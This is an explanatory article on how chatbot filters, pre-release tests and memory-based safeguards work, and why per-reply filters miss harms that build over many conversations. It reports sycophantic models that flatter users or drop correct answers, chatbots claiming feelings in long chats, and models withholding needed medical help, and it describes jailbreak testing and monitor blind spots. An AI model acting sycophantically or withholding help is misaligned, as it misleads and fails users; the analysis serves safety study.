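# Output Filters, Pre-Release Tests and Long-Term Monitoring of Deployed Language Models

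## How chatbots are filtered, tested and updated

A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that holds written or spoken conversations with people. Its core is a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its makers have trained the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. Companies that run chatbots guard against harmful replies mainly in two ways. Output filters score messages and replies during use, and block, replace or flag those that score too high. Pre-release tests examine a new or updated model before it reaches all its users. Longitudinal monitoring, the repeated measurement of the same users or the same model over weeks or longer, would cover what happens after release.

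ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which relies on Business Insider's account of an OpenAI press briefing on 2 December. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave the weekly number as "more than 900 million". These are OpenAI's own counts, and they don't show how long each person has been using ChatGPT.

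### The path of one message

Suppose a user writes that she has had another fight with her sister and asks whether to stop talking to her. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their products in different levels of detail, but the message would go through roughly the same steps in both.

A company may first sort users by age. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, from August 2026, describes how the company places anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom its system estimates to be under 18, in a version of ChatGPT with stricter protections. A filter may then score the message itself. The question about the sister would pass this input check, which is meant to stop messages such as a request for instructions to make a chemical weapon.

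Next the software assembles the text that the model will process. It starts with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company. Anthropic explained in a December 2025 post on user wellbeing that Claude's system prompt includes guidance on sensitive conversations. The software then adds any stored facts about the user, everything the user and the chatbot have written so far in the session, and the new message. A session is one uninterrupted conversation between a user and a chatbot. The software has to supply all this text again for every reply because the conversation does not change the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour.

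The model now generates its reply, a fragment of a word at a time. Its training has made it likely to refuse some requests and to handle others with care. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to respond with compassion to a user who mentions suicidal thoughts and to point that user towards helplines, professionals, friends or family. This learned behaviour is separate from any filter, so a model can refuse a request even when no filter is running, and a filter can still block a reply that the model has generated.

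An output filter scores the reply, either as it is generated or once it is complete. If the score stays low, the user gets the answer. Otherwise, the next step depends on the product and the kind of danger. On Claude.ai, a small model scans active conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including in fiction. When it finds them, a banner shows ways to reach human support, and the conversation can continue. OpenAI's response to attempts to obtain sexual material involving children is much harsher. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that ChatGPT will remove the conversation, show a warning and suspend the user's access for 24 hours.

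After the reply appears, the conversation stays in the user's history, and the chatbot may use some of it in later sessions. Memory, in a chatbot, is information from earlier sessions that the software supplies to the model in later ones. ChatGPT has two basic forms of memory. Saved memories are separate notes, and OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* lists a user's name, favourite colour and dietary preferences as examples. Reference to chat history draws more loosely on past conversations, so if someone once mentioned liking Thai food, that may affect a later answer about lunch. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can also use custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, and a newer version keeps a running summary that it updates as the user's circumstances change. The system selects what seems relevant and does not keep every detail.

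If the user returns three weeks later for help with a family birthday, the quarrel with her sister may shape the answer, even though she has not mentioned it again. ChatGPT can list the sources it used beneath a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may omit some of the factors that shaped the reply. Deleting the old chat may not help, because a memory saved from it is a separate record. She can use a temporary chat, which creates no memories, or switch memory off, though OpenAI keeps a separate, limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

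OpenAI may also train future models on stored conversations from personal accounts if the user has left the relevant setting on. By default, it does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most filters are classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Developers usually make one by training a model on examples with labels such as "harmful" and "harmless". The classifier gives each piece of text a score, often between 0 and 1, which is higher for text that resembles the harmful examples. Text that scores above a set threshold triggers the filter. If the threshold is 0.8, a reply that scores 0.83 triggers the filter and one that scores 0.79 goes through, even if the two are very similar.

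A filter can flag harmless text, which is a false positive, or let harmful text through, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless items that the filter flags, and the false negative rate is the share of all harmful items that it misses. Raising the threshold for flagging generally lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. To reduce one rate without raising the other, a developer needs a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless items. OpenAI claims that the image classifier Kumari describes achieved this in early internal evaluations, cutting the number of images that needed review by 48% while finding about as many abusive images as the existing system.

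Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* and the technical paper behind it, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describe the structure and error rates of a text filter that Anthropic runs on Claude. The filter mainly targets help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generated artificial training examples for it from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what Claude may and may not help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example.

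The first version used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic tested it against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. But the classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge in the later paper that both problems limited the system's practical use.

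Its successor works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the network already produces as it generates text. The probe therefore takes little extra computation and can run on all traffic. When the probe's score is high, a larger classifier scores the reply together with the request, since some replies look harmless on their own. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so Anthropic can set that threshold low. According to a summary by United Nations University, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges.

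For those exchanges the final decision combines both scores, with a weight of 55% on the probe and 45% on the larger classifier. Take an exchange that the probe scores at 0.9 and the classifier at 0.3. The combined score is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.63, which would lead to a refusal at a threshold of 0.6 and to an ordinary answer at 0.7. (The scores and thresholds here are invented; the weights are not.)

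Over one month of filtering Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries. That is 500 mistaken refusals per million, compared with 3,800 at a rate of 0.38%. If ChatGPT used a filter with the same 0.05% error rate and each of its 1.2 billion weekly users sent one harmless message a week, about 600,000 people would be wrongly refused each week.

False negatives are harder to count because nobody has a list of the harmful exchanges that the filter missed. Companies therefore pay people to attack their systems (red-teaming). Anthropic reports that red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on the new system over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak (a single method that works across many queries). These figures describe how well the filter resists deliberate attacks.

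The classifier in this example bases its decision on an exchange. Some safeguards, called stateful safeguards, also consider a user's earlier messages or conversations. OpenAI announced one in October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. That pause requires a count that carries over between sessions.

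### Checks before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) probably gives the fullest public list of the checks that a chatbot update goes through. It describes the company's process as of May 2025.

Benchmarks, which OpenAI calls offline evaluations, are fixed sets of tasks that measure how well a model does at skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. OpenAI uses the results as a proxy for how useful the model will be to people. In expert testing, which is less formal, staff who know how OpenAI wants its models to behave talk to the new version and judge whether its manner seems right. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks" internally. Safety tests measure how often the model gives a dangerous or unsuitable answer. They focus on malicious users but also cover people asking about suicide or health. For its most capable models, OpenAI also does red-teaming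 and checks whether the release could help people cause severe harm, for example with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The last check is a small trial on real users, called an A/B test. Some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares the groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The test measures how people react to the model during the trial.

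Anthropic outlines a similar process, with safety evaluations, risk assessments and bias evaluations before a release. Its December 2025 post gives unusually specific results for tests on suicide and self-harm, which used both single messages and longer conversations. In single-turn tests, where the model receives one message with no history, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of the clearly risky messages, compared with 97.2% for its predecessor, Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of the benign messages. In multi-turn tests, where a scenario unfolds over several messages, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of cases and Opus 4.1 in 56%, a much wider gap than on single messages.

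Anthropic also runs some tests that start partway through a conversation. It takes real conversations that users shared through the feedback button, often ones that an older model handled badly, and has the new model continue them as if the earlier replies were its own. In the conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time. For other behaviour, the company uses an automated audit in which one model plays a user across dozens of exchanges and another grades the transcript. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

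### Updates and user ratings

A chatbot's behaviour can change after release, though users may see the same interface. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each combining many smaller changes that the company had first tested separately. At OpenAI's developer conference in September 2026, Sam Altman presented a new version of the GPT Sol model only one week after its predecessor had come out, according to Hospodářské noviny's *20 novinek od OpenAI* (2026).

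OpenAI describes making an update in three steps. Its engineers start with a model already trained on a large body of text. They then train it on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

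The weight given to each signal can change which of two replies the training favors. For example, if the only signals are correctness and user approval, one reply might score 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for approval, and another 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness carries 80% of the weight, the first reply wins by 0.82 to 0.66. If it carries 30%, the second wins by 0.81 to 0.62.

Developers often measure user approval with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users tend to rate a reply soon after reading it. The user who asked about her sister can tell immediately whether the answer was pleasant to read, but she may need weeks to find out whether the advice was good, and by then she is unlikely to go back and change her rating. Training on these ratings therefore rewards replies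 that please users in the moment. OpenAI acknowledges that the ratings can favour more agreeable responses, and it listed them among the probable causes of the problem that led it to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

The resulting fault is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms the user's interests. A sycophantic model may praise a poor plan, or give up a correct answer because the user objects. To reduce this tendency, Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more, but found that users could experience this as excessive and reduced the pushback in Opus 4.5. The company sees a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy.

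Apart from a few stateful safeguards, the usual checks judge a single reply, an exchange, one long conversation or the reactions of a small group in a brief trial. But people use chatbots for months. OpenAI says teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but even 15 minutes a day adds up to about 90 hours a year. Can these checks catch a harm that builds up over hundreds of individually acceptable replies while the model itself is changing?

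## What makes a harm cumulative

Cumulative harm depends on the repetition, order or persistence of exchanges, so no single reply accounts for it. A simple test is whether any of the replies would have harmed the person if she had received it alone. If none would have, but the whole sequence leaves her worse off, the harm is cumulative.

A woman might ask a chatbot every evening whether a friend has betrayed her, and each time it answers that her hurt is understandable and that the friend's silence does seem odd. Ninety such answers might end the friendship, even though a single one would probably have no effect.

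Section 234 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 recognises cumulative harm where a person repeatedly encounters content of a particular kind, or encounters it in combination with content of a different kind. The Act covers only physical and psychological harm, so it is unclear whether a lost skill would qualify. Recital 29 of the European Union's AI Act is vaguer, including harms that "may be accumulated over time" among those that manipulative AI systems can cause.

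Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, apply the idea to chatbots. They call the whole sequence of a user's exchanges a "trajectory", which includes the timing and context of the exchanges and the changes in the user and the system. A chat history records only part of this and leaves out how the woman understood the answers and whether she also talked to her brother. They also see accumulation as more than a count of small failures, because an answer can seem more credible when repeated, the chatbot's request for information can become more persuasive once the user trusts it, and a later reply can undo the damage of an earlier one.

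How much an effect builds up depends on how long it lasts. Suppose each evening's answer adds one unit to the woman's suspicion, and a share *d* of her existing suspicion survives until the next evening. After *n* evenings the total is 1 + *d* + *d*² + … + *d*ⁿ⁻¹, which equals (1 − *d*ⁿ)/(1 − *d*). If half the suspicion fades overnight (*d* = 0.5), the total never gets above 2. If only 1% fades (*d* = 0.99), it reaches about 60 after 90 evenings. These numbers are invented, and real suspicion surely grows less regularly. But the replies could be identical in both cases, and a filter that scores them one at a time would give them the same scores, because *d* depends on the woman and her life and nobody can determine it from the text.

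Some writers use similar terms for other things. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a risk "accumulative" when many AI-driven disruptions weaken a civilisation until a further shock brings an irreversible collapse. Li and colleagues borrow from her work but apply the idea to everyday use. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use "cascading effects" to mean effects that compound as the parts of an AI system act on one another.

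### Neighbouring cases

Several other problems resemble cumulative harm because they involve long periods, long conversations or large totals. The table applies the test to invented examples.

| Situation | Example | Is there a cumulative harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A rare severe reply | One reply in a million tells a user to stop taking her heart medicine, and she does. | No. That reply would do the damage without any others. |
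| A delayed effect of one reply | A chatbot gives the wrong tax deadline, and the user has to pay a fine eight months later. | No. Time passes, but one reply still accounts for the loss. |
| A long but harmless conversation | A user plans a garden over 300 messages. | No. The user has lost nothing. |
| A small harm spread over many people | A wrong bus time costs each of a million people two minutes. | No. The total is large, but nobody's loss depends on their own history with the chatbot. |
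| A harmful sequence of acceptable replies | A user hears for 90 evenings that her suspicions are understandable, and drops a good friend. | Yes. |

Long conversations can also go wrong in a way that the table leaves out. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, separate "compositional" behaviour, in which each reply can seem benign but the repeated pattern is harmful, from "emergent" behaviour, which appears only after several turns. For example, they cite research in which chatbots claimed feelings or a relationship with the user disproportionately often later in a conversation. A test that examines only the first reply would miss both problems. An output filter can score the fortieth reply as easily as the first, so it may catch emergent behaviour if the reply is plainly bad. It is less likely to catch compositional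 behaviour, because each reply may seem benign on its own.

### The trajectory neglect argument

Li and colleagues base their Trajectory Neglect Thesis on such cases. Its premise is that acceptable parts do not guarantee an acceptable whole. Their example resembles the woman's case. Someone repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible interpretation and avoids prohibited content, yet over many sessions the assistant keeps validating the same story and learns which explanations the user accepts. They present this as an illustration and do not claim that it happens in every system.

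The premise needs only one possible case, so it is hard to dispute. A filter could block the fortieth reassurance only if it tracked how many came before. A defender of filters who answers that a good enough filter would block it is therefore describing a stateful safeguard, which no longer judges the reply by itself.

Li and colleagues argue that cumulative harms are harder to see than other harms. An investigator can copy a dangerous answer and inspect it, but a gradual loss of confidence leaves no such record. Working out the cause is also harder. If a man becomes more isolated while he uses a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed to his isolation, or he may have turned to it because he was already isolated, or both. A researcher who wants to measure the change also has to choose an outcome, a starting point and a period, whereas a test of outputs often has a clear target and a repeatable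 scoring method. Li and colleagues add that these difficulties are not evidence that the harm is absent, nor are they evidence that it is present.

They conclude from this that a clean sample of outputs does not show that a system is safe for sustained use. The same applies to a test with several turns if the evaluators label only the final answer. This claim about what test results show seems right, but it leaves open whether sustained use does any damage. A company could accept the claim and still expect to find none.

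The thesis also makes the bolder claim that people who work on AI safety underestimate cumulative harms because they prioritize vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. The part about single outputs has some support. Ibrahim and colleagues cite reviews from 2023 and 2024 which found that most safety evaluations looked at individual responses to researcher-written prompts. Anthropic has since published results for longer conversations, and OpenAI has said it is developing such tests, though even a long conversation is much shorter than months of use. But showing that people underestimate a harm requires an estimate of its true size, which Li and colleagues do not offer.

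### The comparison with social media

Li and colleagues cite research on social media as evidence that sequences matter, and one of their main sources is Slater's 2007 theory of reinforcing spirals. In this theory, people choose content partly because it fits their existing views, the content then affects those views, and the changed views guide the next choice. The spiral does not always escalate, since other experiences can weaken it. A chatbot user's next question may likewise be partly a product of the previous answers. So if the woman keeps asking about her friend, that does not prove she would have wanted to keep asking without those answers.

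Feedback from other people can have a similar effect. In a 2021 study that Li and colleagues describe, Brady and others found that users who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it again. The researchers measured what people posted, which may differ from how angry they felt. It is also unclear how far the finding applies to private chats with a chatbot, where there is no audience to give approval, although the chatbot's own agreement might have the same effect.

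People also differ in how strongly media affect them. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Beyens and others, which found that social media use was associated with higher momentary well-being in some adolescents, lower well-being in others, and little or no difference in the rest. The study does not establish causation, but it shows how an average can mislead. If a chatbot raised the well-being of nine users in ten by 0.6 points and lowered that of the tenth by 5 points, the average change would be +0.04, and the product would look slightly beneficial.

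Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* recounts a much graver case. Molly Russell, a London schoolgirl, was 14 when she died by self-harm in 2017. Instagram and Pinterest had shown her many posts about depression, self-harm and suicide. In 2022 a coroner ruled that these posts had contributed to her death, and that the platforms' algorithms had sent her harmful material she never asked for. A strict filter might have blocked some of these posts individually, which casts doubt on the article's suggestion that a single recommendation in such a sequence looks harmless. The ruling therefore supports the view that repeated exposure can do serious damage more strongly than the view that acceptable items can add up to a harm.

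Li and colleagues call their comparison conceptual and say that it identifies mechanisms to investigate, not that it proves anything about chatbots. They suspect that the loop between user and system may be tighter in a chatbot than in a feed, but they label this a hypothesis and have no comparison of effect sizes to back it. A feed mostly selects and orders existing posts, while a chatbot can write a new answer to the user's latest objection and, with memory switched on, carry an assumption about her from one session to the next. The same assistant may also help with her work, relationships and shopping, so something it infers in one area can affect its advice in another.

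### Loss, baseline and comparison

Months of chatbot use can change a person without harming her. To call the change a harm, one has to specify what she lost, the baseline for measuring the loss, and what would probably have happened without the chatbot.

Evaluators cannot settle these points by reading the replies. Ibrahim and colleagues note that an evaluator can classify a reply as friendly or empathetic without learning whether it made the user unhealthily dependent.

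Suppose a pupil uses a chatbot as a study coach. In September she asks it for hints, and by spring she is pasting in whole exercises. She can solve 40% of her exercises unaided in September and 50% in June, while similar pupils without the coach go from 40% to 65%. She has improved by ten percentage points, but she is fifteen points below where she would probably have been without the coach. Because children are supposed to improve, a pupil can suffer a serious loss without her ability ever going down, and her homework marks might even rise throughout.

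European regulators use a similar comparison for a narrower purpose. The AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's decisions in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) includes a test of whether the technique leads people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. In judging how serious a harm is, authorities should consider the person's existing state, the cumulative effects of several actions, how long the harm lasts, and whether it is reversible. The Commission excludes harms from outside causes that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control, such as depression caused by events elsewhere in a user's life. The pupil's coach would probably fall outside the ban, since it can do her homework without manipulating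 or deceiving her.

The case of the woman with the nightly question is harder to judge than it first appears. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals and keeps hearing that the other person is probably just busy. They see nothing wrong with that answer on its own, but think that weeks of it can delay an honest look at the situation. Their example involves comfort rather than suspicion, but in both cases, whether the chats did harm depends on facts outside them. If the friend really has betrayed the woman, the chatbot has encouraged a true belief and she may have lost little by ending the friendship. It also matters whether she would otherwise have brooded alone or asked her brother, who might have told her to ring the friend.

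A lonely man might talk to a chatbot every night and feel better. Li and colleagues cite studies in which people felt less lonely right after using an AI companion, across a week of use. Taken alone, that is a benefit, and the number of hours he spends doesn't make it less of one. Anderson and colleagues warn that people get used to such gains and that the gains may not last, but losing them would only return him to where he started. He is worse off than before if he stops answering his neighbour's invitations, would have kept answering them without the chatbot, and suffers from the lack of that company.

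A driver who has followed a map application for ten years may no longer be able to cross her own city without it. No single instruction caused this loss of skill, so it is clearly cumulative. Whether it is a harm is much less clear, because she may never have cared about finding her own way and she got convenience in return. The same loss matters for an ambulance driver who has to reach a patient when the signal fails.

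### Whose standard counts

The driver and the lonely man may both say that they are content. An observer might disagree, and it isn't obvious who should prevail.

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional harm from AI to include damage to a person's well-being or emotional autonomy "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual". On its account, a chatbot may gradually change what a user cares about and notices, so that she can't easily see what she has stopped caring about. The paper compares this process to adaptive preferences, a term in philosophy for wants that people form to fit their circumstances. For example, someone with no chance of an education may come to say that she never wanted one. If a chatbot has changed a user in this way, her satisfaction would be poor evidence that she hasn't been harmed.

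This view can become impossible to refute. If complaints show harm and contentment shows deeper harm, no user could provide evidence that a chatbot had been good for her. An observer who overrules a contented user should have to point to something checkable, such as a skill she no longer has or friends she no longer sees.

Under the Commission's guidelines, authorities should normally ask how a technique would affect an average person in the group that the system targets. Where that is difficult, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised, they may look at particular individuals instead. Chatbots with memory adapt to each user, so this exception could matter a good deal for them.

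Anderson and colleagues would give the user more control. They want companies to offer an optional mode that serves long-term well-being and sometimes pushes back, but states its reasons and lets the user overrule it. They concede that making the mode optional does not fully answer the objection that it would be paternalistic, because defaults and labels also steer people. They also propose asking consenting users about outcomes such as regret days or weeks after a conversation. This helps with the problem of contentment, because a user who still approves of the change after a month away from the chatbot gives better evidence than one who approves in the middle of a session.

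The right standard also depends on the harm. User dependence is a continued or growing need for the chatbot that the user finds hard to reduce and that leads her to give up something she values. Because this definition depends on her own values, an observer cannot call her dependent if she has given up nothing she cares about. Loss of independent judgement is a decline in a person's ability or readiness to form accurate beliefs and make her own decisions without the chatbot. Others may notice this decline before she does, and an observer can test for it by giving her a problem to solve alone.

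Neither standard is enough if it covers only the user. Ifländer and colleagues point out that the people around her may bear part of the harm. The friend discussed in the nightly conversations may never have used a chatbot, yet she could lose a friendship without knowing why.

### Advice, friendship and tools

An obvious objection is that ordinary life also changes people gradually, so if gradual influence is a danger, every good teacher is dangerous. Teachers and old friends change how we think over many years, usually without any single remark that explains the change. Calculators have made most of us worse at long division.

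Most of this influence falls outside the definition because it involves no loss, or a loss that people knowingly accept in exchange for something better. Li and colleagues similarly point out that chatbot advice is often meant to change what people believe or do, and that a useful assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. The Commission also keeps lawful persuasion outside the EU's ban.

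Some friendships do meet the definition. A friend who takes your side in every quarrel for ten years can leave you with nobody else to talk to. There is no reason to exempt people from the definition. The objection works against anyone who thinks only machines can do this kind of harm.

Anderson and colleagues argue for examining chatbots more closely than friends because companies have trained chatbots largely on immediate approval, whereas we trust mentors, therapists and parents to tell us what we do not want to hear. This comparison slightly overstates how candid people are, since plenty of friends flatter. The fair comparison is with whoever the user would otherwise have turned to, and some users would have had nobody.

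A better reason is scale. A flattering friend affects a few people, who may also have blunter friends. A company that makes its chatbot slightly more agreeable does so for hundreds of millions of people in the same week. Even if only one in a thousand of them came to harm over the following year, hundreds of thousands of people would be harmed. Unlike a circle of friends, the company can also compare users who received the change with users who did not, and reverse it.

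## What an output filter can and cannot detect

An output filter can stop a dangerous reply before the user reads it. But a filter that scores each reply separately, however accurate, cannot distinguish the first reassurance a user receives from the sixtieth, as a short proof shows.

### The same replies, a different outcome

An output filter receives only the text of a reply and either passes or blocks it. A history is a list of replies, with the recipient and time of each. Suppose that histories A and B contain exactly the same replies and differ only in who received them or when, and that A leaves someone worse off while B harms nobody. The filter must give each reply in A the same verdict as the matching reply in B. So it either passes every reply in both histories and misses the harm in A, or blocks at least one reply in A and also blocks the matching, harmless reply in B.

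The proof does not depend on how the filter works, so a larger model or better training examples would not help. It also holds for filters that output a score, because identical texts get identical scores. If the filter is partly random, identical texts still have the same chance of being blocked.

Suppose a chatbot sends the reply "Your hurt makes sense, and you did nothing wrong" to sixty people, once each, after sixty unrelated quarrels. They all feel a little better and get on with their lives. Now suppose it sends the same reply on sixty consecutive nights to one woman who has quarreled with a friend. She stops wondering about her own part in the quarrel and eventually stops speaking to her friend. The filter receives the same sixty texts in both cases, so it cannot tell the harmful case from the harmless one.

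Two histories can also differ only in spacing or order. Sixty reassurances over ten years would probably do the woman little harm. A man may keep his savings if a chatbot praises his business plan and then lists its risks, but invest them if it lists the risks first.

Whether even a single reply is harmful can depend on who receives it. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2026), Monperrus and Stenqvist describe a chatbot that tells someone with paranoid thoughts that it understands why they feel everyone is against them. The same sentence might comfort a boy whose classmates really are bullying him. They call such cases "relational failures, not content failures" and say that no keyword filter would catch them. A modern classifier is much better than a keyword filter, but it couldn't tell from the reply alone which of the two was reading it.

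Some filters, such as the second stage of Anthropic's, score the user's message together with the reply. The proof then applies to exchanges. If the woman and the sixty strangers also type the same question, the filter gives them the same verdicts. Even a filter that processes a whole session can't distinguish sixty short sessions with one woman from sixty with different people.

The proof's weak point in practice is its premise that the replies are the same. By the fortieth night the woman may mention what the chatbot told her last week, or write that she no longer sees anyone else, and the reply may refer to this. A filter could use such traces to do better than chance. How much better depends on how closely harmful sequences resemble harmless ones, which the proof doesn't establish. Families' accounts suggest that the resemblance may be close. As Anderson and colleagues summarise them,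 families describe weeks of growing reliance, social withdrawal, lost sleep and grandiose ideas, and rarely a single catastrophic reply. But these families already believe that a chatbot did harm, and their accounts don't show how many of the replies a good filter would have flagged.

### What a lower threshold costs

A company might try to protect the woman by making its filter stricter. Suppose the reassuring reply scores 0.3 and the threshold is 0.8, so all 120 replies in the two histories pass. They all still pass if the company lowers the threshold to 0.4, but the filter blocks them all at 0.2. No setting blocks the woman's sixty replies and passes the other sixty, so the company can protect her only by blocking the same reassurance for everyone else.

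How often the stricter filter blocks replies needlessly depends on how common cases like hers are. If one such reply in a hundred belongs to a harmful series, the filter blocks 99 unrelated replies for each one that does. Even that one may be harmless, since the first few nights probably did the woman no damage.

Withholding help can also hurt people. *IatroBench* (2026) tested six language models for clinical omission, which means failing to give needed medical help. All six had average omission-harm scores above zero, ranging from 0.79 to 2.28. Their scores for harm from what they did say were lower, and below 0.5 for four of the six. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for harm from what it said. These scores call for caution because Opus, an Anthropic model, did the grading and was also one of the six models tested. The GPT-5.2 result was also not statistically significant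 under the preregistered analysis. The benchmark measures what models themselves hold back, but a filter that blocks a useful answer also leaves the user without help.

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) found a similar trade-off among existing safety methods: those that suppressed more harm also refused more harmless requests. The paper introduced TrajSafe, a monitor trained to decide when to step in during a conversation. Across three models, TrajSafe reduced harmful replies more than the other methods did and refused fewer harmless requests, only slightly more than the models refused with no added defence. A monitor that relied on a prompt alone intervened in everything, regardless of risk, and still improved safety only moderately. When TrajSafe stepped in on malicious requests, it tended to ask a question or steer the conversation elsewhere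 instead of refusing. Results on malicious requests may not carry over to a lonely person who wants comfort.

False alarms do less harm when the intervention is gentler. If the chatbot asks what the friend might say about the quarrel, the question barely inconveniences the sixty strangers, so a company can set a lower threshold for asking it than for blocking a reply. But without memory, the chatbot would ask everyone every time, and the woman would probably have learned to ignore the question by the sixtieth night.

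### Filters with memory

The proof covers only filters without memory, and developers can add memory. In this example a counter is enough. The system could count the reassuring replies each user has received in the past 30 days and step in when the count reaches 20. The woman would reach 20 on the twentieth night, with forty nights still to come, while each of the strangers would have a count of one.

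OpenAI has built something more elaborate. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. Suppose a user writes on Monday that he sees no reason to go on, and on Thursday starts a new conversation with a question about the dose of a medicine. (The example is invented.) The system would work roughly like this:

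1. A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes a note about what the user said on Monday.
2. The system keeps the note for a limited time. OpenAI does not intend it for personalisation or as a long-term memory.
3. On Thursday, the system uses the note only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern.
4. ChatGPT, which OpenAI has trained to take account of such notes, may then withhold the details, try to calm the situation or suggest something safer.

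Thursday's question would look routine without the note. OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists about when to create a note, how much earlier context matters and how long ChatGPT should use it. The notes change what the model receives before it replies, so they are not strictly filters.

OpenAI tested the May updates on difficult conversations that imitated high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply. It reported these improvements:

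| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The gains within one conversation probably come mostly from new training, because the notes carry information between conversations.

These percentages are probably relative, but OpenAI gives no starting rates, so nobody can calculate the absolute gains from its figures. If ChatGPT had replied safely in 40% of the long self-harm conversations, a relative gain of 50% would raise that to 60%, and a gain of 50 percentage points would raise it to 90%. Because no rate can exceed 100%, the actual starting rate was at most about 67% if the gain is relative (100 ÷ 1.5) and 50% if it is in percentage points. On either reading, ChatGPT had failed at least a third of these tests before the updates. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the failure rate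 in everyday use was presumably lower.

In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score for accuracy matters because a false note can affect several later conversations, while a wrong verdict from an ordinary filter affects one reply. Deleting the notes after a while limits this damage and eases worries about privacy, but a harm that takes six months to develop may outlast them. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes, so the notes seem to have little effect on ordinary use.

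All of these are internal tests. According to a Santa Clara University article on chatbot psychosis, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI's earlier mental-health figures because the company had not described its method in detail. The missing starting rates in May are a similar problem.

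The tests also cover only acute danger. None measured whether users became dependent on ChatGPT or lost independent judgement. OpenAI mentions biology and cyber security as other areas where similar methods might help.

A developer could extend the notes to dependence, but would first have to decide what to record and when to act. If a user mentions suicide, a careful reply that evening is worth some false alarms. It is much less clear what ChatGPT should do about a contented user who has asked for advice on forty evenings. Developers can't train a classifier to match a standard that experts don't share, and experts don't always agree even about crises. In an earlier evaluation of replies about mental health, OpenAI's panel of physicians and psychologists disagreed as much as 29% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, according to Platformer.

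Even a complete record of a user's conversations would leave out the rest of her life, such as a blunt sister who talks her out of her suspicions. Her messages might contain clues about that life, but a program that searches a large user base for rare cases will also raise many false alarms.

### Alarms without a response

A filter can also detect a problem but make no difference because nobody acts on the result. The conversations of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, are an example.

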